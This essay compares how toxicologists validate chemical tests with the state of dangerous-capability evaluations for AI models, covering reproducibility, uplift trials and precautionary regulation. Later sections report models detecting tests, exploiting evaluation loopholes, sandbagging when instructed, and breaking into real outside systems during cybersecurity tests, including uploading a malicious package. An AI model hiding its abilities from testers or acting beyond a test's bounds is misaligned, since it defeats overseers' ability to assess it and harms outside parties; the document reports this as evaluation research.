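# Regulating hazards for which no validated test yet exists

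## What a validated test is and why some hazards lack one

Agencies that regulate chemicals, pesticides and medicines rely on laboratory tests to identify products that can injure people or wildlife. Over several decades they have agreed on ways to check these tests, so that officials in one country can trust results from a laboratory in another. Some hazards reach the market before such a test exists. Manufacturers sold engineered particles a few nanometres across, and chemicals that scientists suspected of disturbing hormones, while toxicologists still disagreed about how to measure the danger of either. Legislators and agencies had to decide whether to regulate these products before that disagreement was settled. Governments now face a similar problem with advanced AI, because the tests for whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe are new and experts dispute them.

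In toxicology, a *hazard* is the capacity of a substance or system to cause harm, whatever the exposure, while *risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm given actual exposure or use. Sulphuric acid is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and on a factory floor, but the risk is much lower in the drum. An *assay* is a laboratory procedure that measures a defined property or effect, and its *endpoint* is the particular effect it is meant to detect, such as reduced fertility. Most assays provide information only about hazard. To estimate risk, an assessor also needs the relation between dose and harm, and an estimate of how much of the substance people are exposed to.

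A *validated test* is one that scientists have shown to be reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the test methods that chemical regulators in its 38 member countries share. Its 2005 *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods*, known as Guidance Document 34, is the standard account of how to validate a test.

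### How scientists validate a test

*Reliability* is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated, within one laboratory and across several. *Relevance* is how meaningful the result is for the harm in question. A test can easily be reliable without being relevant, since it can give the same wrong answer about the harm in every laboratory.

A test method is validated for a defined use and, according to the OECD glossary, "is never valid in an absolute sense". That use determines how much proof the method needs. A screening test is quick and helps an agency decide what to examine next. One example measures whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone oestrogen acts on cells. A definitive test, such as a study of reproduction over two generations of animals, should yield enough data to characterise the hazard without further work. Some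 screening tests can identify active substances but cannot show that a substance is inactive, so a negative result from them proves little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar procedure called qualification. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Summary Minutes Scientific Advisory Committee on Alternative Toxicological Methods Meeting* (2025), FDA officials described qualification to the committee in September 2025 as a formal conclusion that a tool works reliably for its stated "context of use". They added that a screening method needs less supporting data than one that will replace a pivotal safety study.

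The developer then fixes a protocol in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the test to follow. It includes the decision criteria, the rule for classifying a set of readings as positive, negative or equivocal. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a mediocre test look excellent, so the OECD wants the rule in place before the main study and a documented scientific reason for any later change. Before the main study, at least one laboratory other than the developer's own also tries the method in a small trial called prevalidation, because experience has shown that tests that do well in their developers' hands, or on a narrow range of chemicals, may do worse in other laboratories or on other chemicals.

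The main study needs *reference substances*, whose effects scientists already know. These should resemble the chemicals that the test will later be used on, and should include strongly active, weakly active and inactive substances. Organisers normally label them with codes so that the technicians do not know which result to expect. If a sample is dangerous, organisers can send its safety data in a sealed envelope and require a written explanation if anyone opens it.

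The evidence for the known effects against which a test is checked is a weak point in validation. Human data would be best for judging harm to humans, but they come mostly from accidents, workplaces and a few clinical or volunteer studies, often without good records of the dose. They are especially scarce for chemicals that do *not* cause the effect, which are needed to calculate how often a test gives a false positive. Animal results therefore become the default reference, and a test's "relevance" for humans often means that it agrees with an older test on rats.

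Several laboratories then run the protocol on the same substances. The OECD considers three or four laboratories enough in many cases, but 37 laboratories in 15 countries took part in a 1998 and 1999 trial of a test on duckweed, a small floating plant. They grew it for seven days in water containing potassium dichromate or 3,5-dichlorophenol, both well-studied poisons, and calculated the concentration that halved its growth rate. For potassium dichromate, the middle half of 61 results for the species *Lemna minor* lay between 2 and 4 milligrams per litre, and the middle half of 28 results for *Lemna gibba*, a close relative, lay between 8 and 30. Two laboratories accounted for much of the disagreement between laboratories over *Lemna minor*. An agency can use such figures to judge how much of the difference between two companies' reports is noise.

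For duckweed, the organisers could largely assume relevance and concentrate on reproducibility, because the plant in the beaker belongs to the group that regulators want to protect. A test on cells in a dish needs an argument that its results apply to a living person, and for several of the hazards that matter here, that argument is the difficult part.

The last step is independent review. A panel of scientists who took no part in developing the test, and who do not stand to gain from the outcome, examines the evidence, including the data from unsuccessful runs. (The duckweed trial never had a formal peer review. Experts from the member countries agreed on the method anyway, in late 2003, after a long argument about its endpoints and statistics.)

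A test can complete these steps and still be poor. The OECD calls a method *validated* if its performance has been measured, and *valid* if that performance is sufficient for the purpose. Nor does validation oblige a regulator to act on the result. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* separates three things that people often confuse: validation of a method, its adoption as an international standard, and a regulator's acceptance of the data for a particular decision. The international standard is usually an OECD *test guideline*, an officially agreed protocol. The OECD counted more than 160 harmonised test methods in a December 2024 brochure. Under a 1981 decision, member countries must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if those laboratories followed a guideline and the rules of good laboratory practice, but each country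 can still decide what the data mean.

Regulators also use many tests that were never formally validated. The OECD acknowledged in 2005 that its own guidelines rested largely on methods that agencies had accepted through long use, without formal validation by present-day criteria. Agencies can also consider results from newer unvalidated methods, although the OECD discourages them from accepting the methods themselves without a written justification. Regulators can therefore have evidence about a hazard even when no validated test for it exists. Requiring formal validation before any regulatory action would set a higher standard than regulators have historically applied to themselves.

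Experts from governments, laboratories, industry and animal-welfare groups are revising Guidance Document 34. They expect to finish in 2027, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session description for the 2026 congress of the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro. Part of the work concerns "defined approaches", which combine several non-animal methods under a fixed rule for interpreting the results together. João Barroso of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked in his slides *The future of validation* (2023) whether a new method should be trusted because it matches old animal results or because it measures a biological mechanism that scientists understand. He also asked whether every method needs a trial in many laboratories, which is the slowest and most expensive part of a validation study. Better training and smaller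 transfer studies might replace some of those trials, but Barroso treated reproducibility itself as essential.

### What a positive result is worth

Even a good test makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how common hazards are among the chemicals tested. Suppose an agency has to check 1,000 chemicals, 50 of which are hazardous. Its test has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the hazardous chemicals, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of the harmless ones.

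| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the chemical | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Test clears the chemical | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 140 chemicals, but only 45 of them are hazardous. The other 95 are *false positives*, harmless substances whose makers may have to pay for more studies or give up a product. The test also clears 5 hazardous chemicals. These *false negatives* are arguably worse than untested chemicals because they go on sale with a clean result. A flag is correct about 32% of the time (45 out of 140), while a clearance is correct more than 99% of the time (855 out of 860).

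People tend to find the 32% surprising in a test that sounds 90% accurate. The explanation is *prevalence*, the proportion of hazardous chemicals in the group. Harmless chemicals outnumber hazardous ones by 19 to 1 here, so a small error rate among the harmless produces more flags than a high success rate among the hazardous. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

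If 500 of the 1,000 chemicals were hazardous, the same test would flag 500 and be right about 450 of them, or 90%. If only 10 were hazardous, it would flag 108 and be right about 9, or roughly 8%. Organisers of validation studies have to include plenty of hazardous reference substances to measure sensitivity, so a test can look far more trustworthy in the study than it will when an agency applies it to ordinary commercial chemicals, few of which may have the effect. The OECD notes that nobody can determine the true prevalence precisely; agencies have to estimate it from a sample.

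Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The test in the example classifies 900 of the 1,000 chemicals correctly, but labeling every chemical harmless would be correct for 950 and miss all 50 dangerous ones.

One remedy is to use tests in sequence. If the agency puts the 140 flagged chemicals through a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, and the two tests do not tend to make the same mistakes, about 50 chemicals stay flagged and about 40 of those are hazardous. However, the number of missed hazards rises from 5 to 9 or 10. Whether the second test is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm, which the regulator has to judge because statistics cannot determine it.

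The 90% figures are estimates. If a test detects 18 of the 20 hazardous reference substances in a study, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

### Three ways to lack a test

For some hazards, nobody can fill in the table even roughly, because scientists know the effects of too few substances. The OECD accepts that it may then be impossible to assess a test's predictive capacity rigorously. Scientists can still show that the test gives repeatable results, argue for its relevance from related evidence, and revisit its predictive capacity as data accumulate. The shortage of known substances has different causes for different hazards, and what would help depends on the cause.

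The first difficulty in testing nanomaterials is identifying what is being tested. A *nanomaterial* is made of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Two powders can share a chemical formula but differ in particle size, shape and coating. The particles may also clump, settle or dissolve in water, so the cells or animals may receive something quite different from the labelled material. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol, get different results and be unable to tell whether the test or the sample was at fault. Much recent work therefore deals with how to handle and describe samples. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (2026) reported updated OECD guidance on preparing samples and measuring the dose. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2026) described a new guideline on how nanomaterials dissolve, which builds on an older OECD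 test of water solubility. ICAPO (2026), an animal-protection council that takes part in OECD work, announced guidance on testing what happens to swallowed nanomaterials in the intestine. Laboratories also need common samples to compare their results, and *Setting off on the right path* points method developers to existing databases of reference materials, including nanomaterials.

An *endocrine disruptor* is a chemical that causes harm by interfering with hormones. Chemists can usually identify the substance, but scientists lack an agreed measure of the harmful effect. Hormones regulate growth, metabolism and reproduction, and damage from exposure in the womb may appear only in adulthood. An assay for binding to the oestrogen receptor detects an early step in a long series of events that can lead to harm, and it cannot distinguish a chemical that activates the receptor from one that blocks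 it. It also misses chemicals that act through the thyroid or by other routes that don't involve the receptor. The OECD listed laboratory methods for thyroid disruption among its active areas of work in 2024, and its *Publications on testing and assessment of chemicals* include an expert group's assessments of such methods. Validated assays exist for particular hormonal effects, and the US Environmental Protection Agency uses some of them in its endocrine screening programme. However, experts disagree about which combination of results would show that a chemical does harm, and about what it would take to show that it does not.

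Often, a novel chemical simply hasn't been tested yet. Its manufacturer knows the structure, and accepted methods exist for skin corrosion, acute poisoning, toxicity to fish and many other effects. Agencies can fill in some of the missing data with structure-activity models, which predict a chemical's properties or effects from its molecular structure. These models extrapolate from chemicals already tested, so they are least dependable for structures unlike any of those, which some novel chemicals have.

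A single hazard can fall into several of these categories. A newly invented nanomaterial with suspected hormonal effects would have all of these problems at once. The division is still useful because it shows where funding for tests would help. For a novel chemical, funding can pay for the missing studies, which would remove most of the uncertainty. For a suspected endocrine disruptor, more runs of existing assays may only produce more results of the kind that experts already dispute, and for a poorly described nanomaterial, they may produce results that nobody can compare.

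A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model could carry out, or seriously help with, a severely harmful act such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Testers may give the model exam questions or practical tasks, or compare how well people perform a task with and without its help. In toxicologists' terms, the evaluation assesses hazard, while the model's safeguards and the number of people with access to it affect risk. The score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance, since a model that fails with one set of instructions and tools may succeed with another. The OECD wrote its validation principles for biology-based tests but said they might apply to other methods. Developers already consult dangerous-capability evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, although experts disagree about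 how reliable and relevant the results are.

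## Judging how far AI capability evaluations are from validated tests

Most dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models are roughly at the prevalidation stage by the OECD's standards for chemical tests. The better ones have a protocol, a scoring rule and a comparison group, and their developers repeat them. But nobody has shown that different laboratories would get the same result for the same model, and how closely scores track real harm is unknown. More money and care would bring evaluations part of the way to validation, though the remaining gap comes from properties of AI models that chemicals lack.

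### Do the results repeat?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, ran every task ten times on every model for most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Ten runs per task may be plenty for an average over hundreds of questions. They are few when the worry is a single dangerous task that a model might manage occasionally. Suppose testers give a model 30 attempts at such a task and all 30 fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^30. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

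(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still almost 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure and is easier to remember. Ten failures in a row give an upper limit of about 26%, and it takes 299 to bring the limit below 1%. How reassuring this is depends on who will use the model. At a true success rate of 5%, someone who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, although they must also be able to recognize it.

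An average score can also overstate how reliable a model is. A model that passes a task on 95% of single attempts will pass five independent attempts in a row only about 77% of the time. Single-attempt scores are therefore better evidence of the best a model can do than of what people can count on it to do. A model's best performance matters more for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can discard failed attempts. When people leave a model in charge of something, its reliability matters more.

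Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation, because the results of 30 runs with poor instructions mostly reflect those instructions. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools around one leading model, and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. To reach a 25% success rate, the institute's best set-up needed about 13% as many tokens (units of text) as an unoptimised one. The staff acknowledge that their results may generally understate what models can do.

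A similar doubt applies to a test Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's chemical and biological tests, reports that the human participants had two to three hours for a biological design task, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of about $50 worth of text. The reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing power or to show how its score changes as the allowance grows. A regulator could learn more from that trend than from any single score, because it would show whether performance was still rising when the testers stopped.

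The organisers of the duckweed trial could tell every laboratory to grow its plants for seven days, but standardising AI evaluations involves a trade-off. Giving every model the same prompts and tools would make scores comparable, although it would understate some models' abilities much more than others'. Tailoring the set-up to each model gets closer to its real ability but makes the result depend on the testers' skill.

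Scoring introduces further error. Many evaluations use one AI model to grade another or to play the part of a human user. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) and found that 26 reported no measure of whether graders agreed more often than they would by chance. It also cites work in which an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and a review that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks. In one of those benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

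Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of the valid signal in its tasks, 20% in its simulated users and 25% in its grading, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban admits that the formula is a rule of thumb. Caban also selected the 55 papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. Most of the examples come from commercial tasks, but dangerous-capability evaluations use the same methods, including AI graders.

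No one knows how much a model's score depends on which laboratory tests it. No group of laboratories appears to have published a blind comparison, in which each tests the same set of models without knowing which is which. Such a comparison would be hard to arrange. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means that outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Outside testers may also receive a model slightly different from the released one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave them a version similar to the final one to test for risks such as autonomy, but apparently not for chemical and biological weapons. Nanomaterial laboratories have the same problem when they cannot be sure that two samples are the same material.

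### Does a score predict harm?

Question sets are the cheapest evaluations and the furthest from actual harm. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing what someone claims about a model with what the test measured. They distinguish five kinds of validity: whether a test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an accepted standard, measures the intended ability, generalises to other settings, and takes account of how people will use the result.

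Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only about 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about other sciences, very little to a claim of general scientific reasoning, and even less to the claim that the model could help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raised this doubt about developers' biology tests, and Anthropic itself accepts that evaluators need to know more than how a model performs on a quiz.

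Question sets used to work reasonably well for ruling out danger, because a model that did not know basic virology could hardly teach it. But in 2024 models first beat biologists with doctorates on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, and by 2025 they exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. A screening test that flags every leading model no longer helps an agency decide which ones to examine.

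Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of how this happens. A question's power to distinguish between leading models is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have already seen or trained for the question. The function φ peaks when difficulty and ability match. As *c* rises, easy questions stop contributing, and any leak of the questions reduces what is left. Replacements have to come from the few experts who can still write questions that the best models get wrong, and those experts are expensive. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, lasted about eighteen months before models passed the human score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest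 evaluations no longer register gains in capability.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it could help. Unlike a fixed question set, they can follow up on a vague answer and spot an error that would ruin a plan, but the result is still a handful of opinions. Anthropic relied mainly on such judgments to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. The reviewers mentioned above agreed with the conclusion, but thought that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts and no known cases to check their judgments against, no one can work out how often a panel like this would miss a dangerous model.

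### Trials with people

Controlled trials come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, and call the difference in performance *uplift*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that an early OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4. Another early study, by the research institute RAND, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

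Few companies published their own trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. Anthropic's participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the ratios from this trial. It also lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift among eight participants.

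Other teams worked in real laboratories or recruited more people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which complete beginners attempted a common laboratory procedure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of hands-on work in this area, run by the research group Active Site. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used only problems that people can solve at a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, another developer's model, to assess how much risk releasing the new model would add.

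| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan, up to two days | Uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 5 per group | Procedure in a laboratory | Trend in favour of the AI group, too few people to tell |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Written laboratory protocol | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high with a model (2.8 to 7.9) |
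| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate with models (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Reflection | 10 per group | Written plan, five hours | Not statistically significant |

The ratios in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. For example, if 20% of an internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol and the odds were 4.7 times as high in the group with a model, 54% of that group would have written one, which is only 2.7 times the share. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance and the UK AI Security Institute for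 help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

The eight-week laboratory trial and the computer-based trial seem to contradict each other. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assigned 77 novices to work with leading models with their safety filters switched off, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions, worked without human guidance and could retry as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who was in which group. Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence of tasks, too few to rule out even a fairly large effect in either direction. Pooling all five tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked,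 though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect. On three of the four problem sets for which they had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices made the results worse. The trial was less tightly controlled, since participants knew which group they were in and the researchers could not rule out use of AI outside the study platform. But those flaws alone probably don't explain an estimate of 4.16 with a lower limit of 2.63. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the natural conclusion that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

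Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning stage that involved no laboratory work. This complicates the laboratory result, which many people took as evidence that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. The original coding implied that 56 participants with models had completed the planning stage correctly. By the new count, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This matters for anyone relying on the trial, because errors in a model's advice can disappear with the next version, while a shortage of practical skill would not.

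The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The second finding is only weak evidence that heavier use improved their results, since keen participants may both use the model more and work harder.

Even the best of these trials tests much less than causing real harm would require. The participants were mostly students working on stand-ins for dangerous tasks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. A real attacker would also need materials, secrecy and the will to cause harm. Toxicologists make a comparable inference when they use rats to predict effects in people, but they can check decades of cases to see how often such predictions fail.

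### Missing parts of a validation study

To calculate a test's sensitivity and specificity, a validator needs subjects whose true status is known. Harmless AI models are easy to find, since any small model from a few years ago will do, but there is no agreed example of a dangerous one. A model that had shown clear uplift in a good human trial could serve as a provisional reference for cheaper tests, much as older animal tests serve for newer cell tests, though in both cases the reference itself may be wrong. Developers could also create a matched pair of models, identical except that only one has the harmful knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of training can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones. Such a pair would come close to the coded samples that toxicologists send to laboratories.

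AI testers also haven't agreed on how far a test's results apply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each trial state the population, task, setting and AI system its findings apply to, and that readers treat a single trial as evidence about only that combination. This is one of 33 guidelines the paper proposes for a field that it says has no common standards. Another would require a *P* value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model made no difference) of 0.005 or less for new claims of cause and effect. The significant difference in success that Hong and colleagues found, on one task among people who attended regularly, had a *P* value of 0.025, which is above that threshold.

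For some hazards there is hardly any test to validate. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the 13 capabilities listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on AI research and development, all of which are relevant to losing control of an AI system. Seven more capabilities had only token coverage. Caban, who gives the total as 194,955 questions, describes the gap as extending across all public benchmarks, but the original finding covers only those in the study's sample. Specialised tests do exist for at least one of the missing capabilities, self-replication. On 11 simplified tasks used by the UK AI Security Institute, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, although the institute warns that success on these tasks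 would not guarantee success in the real world.

### How AI models differ from chemicals as test subjects

An AI model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models can increasingly tell a test from ordinary use and have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report, whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that testing before release has become harder to do reliably and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

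The most worrying form of this is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when instructed to, but had not caught one doing it unprompted. Researchers can use the instructed models as known positives to check their detectors. Detectors that read a model's internal activity worked well on a small model but were less accurate on a larger one doing a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures and honest mistakes look alike. Repeating the test does not help, because a model that hides an ability in one run can hide it in all 30.

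AI models also go out of date quickly, whereas a 1990 safety study of a solvent still describes the solvent sold today. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its test report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is dated June 9, 2026, and the company issued another for version 5.1 within months. The duckweed method took about four years to get from its laboratory trial to agreement among governments. No AI model stays current for nearly that long, so validation has to apply to a method that works across many generations of models.

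The third difference is that an AI evaluation can affect real systems outside the test. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to conceal their actions, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered companies' systems during tests. Anthropic later raised its assessment of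 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

Unlike a dangerous sample in a toxicology laboratory, a model under evaluation can look for a way out of the test environment to complete its task. In these incidents, the models behaved worse, apparently because they treated a real network as an exercise. This complicates the usual worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

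### The value of imperfect evaluations

The results still have some value. Regulators have long used chemical tests that nobody formally validated, and a test with unknown error rates can still shift a reasonable person's estimate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the absence of a significant difference in its laboratory trial gave some confidence that mid-2025 models had no large effect. That seems right, because the upper end of the trial's pooled estimate was 2.62, which made a tenfold increase in novices' success very unlikely for those models and tasks. Someone who had seen only benchmark scores, which showed models outperforming experts, might well have feared an increase that large.

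Positive results are usually more trustworthy than negative ones. If a model breaks into a practice network, weak elicitation cannot have produced the success. The main alternative explanations are a faulty task or a memorised answer, and testers can check for both. Trends are also informative. A rise from 5% to 60% on the same self-replication tasks in under three years is hard to dismiss, even if nobody knows what a 60% score means outside the test, and a constant bias in the test would not explain it.

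The strength of a negative result depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The evaluation detects the capability in 70% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A positive result raises the regulator's estimate to 64%, and a negative one lowers it to about 8%. Both changes are large enough to affect a decision about release. Now suppose that dangerous models tend to recognise tests and hide what they can do, so the evaluation catches just 20% of them. A negative result then lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18%.

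## Choosing between early action and waiting for evidence

While scientists develop a validated test, a regulator still has to decide what to do about a product, and people continue to be exposed for as long as it stays on sale. Supporters of the *precautionary principle* hold that lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protection. Their opponents hold that regulators should restrict a product only when its risk has been demonstrated, not merely suspected. Each side can name cases in which the other's advice would have turned out badly, so it helps to ask which features of a case favour acting or waiting.

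### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is the weak form of the principle because it doesn't require governments to act. They can still decide that the threat is minor or the measure too expensive.

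Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators must keep a potentially harmful product off the market until the seller shows that it is safe. The EU already treats some products this way. *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of EU policy, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions to the usual rule that consumers must show a product is dangerous.

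If no validated test exists, neither safety nor harm can be proved, so the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. A product stays off the market if its maker must prove safety, and stays on sale if a regulator must prove harm. Both have happened. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how toxicologists struggled to test irradiated food. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects but leaves many new compounds in the food. Testing these like ordinary additives would have meant isolating every compound and feeding each one to animals, which was impossible. Researchers tried to build in a safety margin by giving animals heavily irradiated food, but the animals refused to eat it.

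American officials had the opposite problem with nanomaterials. As Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, in *Nanotechnology*, explain, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a material might pose an unreasonable risk before it could make manufacturers test it, although it needed the test results to show the risk. (Congress relaxed this requirement in 2016.)

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two forms. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science as fully as they can and describe what remains uncertain. They should consider a minority scientific view if its proponents are credible. The acceptable level of risk is then a political decision, and the response may be a ban, a public warning, a research programme or no action.

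Any measure should be proportionate and consistent with the treatment of similar products. It should also rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. Officials may make a producer prove that a product is safe, but only case by case. The Commission also gives public health more weight than economic considerations, which moves it some way towards the strong form. (EU courts have since worked out what evidence makes such a measure lawful.)

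### Sunstein's objection and the replies

In the early 2000s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, which is that restrictions have risks of their own. Keeping a drug off the market leaves patients untreated, and banning a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one. A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both restricting a product and leaving it unrestricted. Sunstein thought such a rule seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

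Precaution can be a reason both for and against a ban, as it was with the nitrites used to preserve bacon. In the late 1970s Americans debated whether to ban nitrites, because they react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. But nitrites also stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and nobody had found another preservative with all their useful properties.

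In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a related compound to block the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines, according to Hansen and Tickner. Sunstein's objection applies well to the choice between banning nitrites and leaving them alone, but the regulators found a third option, which was to allow nitrites under conditions that limited nitrosamines.

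The objection is also much less damaging to weak precaution. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, and the European Commission asks officials to compare the consequences of acting and of waiting, a comparison that Sunstein says the strong form prevents. Defenders of precaution add that people tend to make this comparison badly. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of histories of environmental and health hazards, observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, whereas the costs of inaction are vaguer and fall later. For example, a manufacturer can tell a minister what a ban will cost next year, but the people who would fall ill in twenty years can't lobby for it because they don't know they will be affected.

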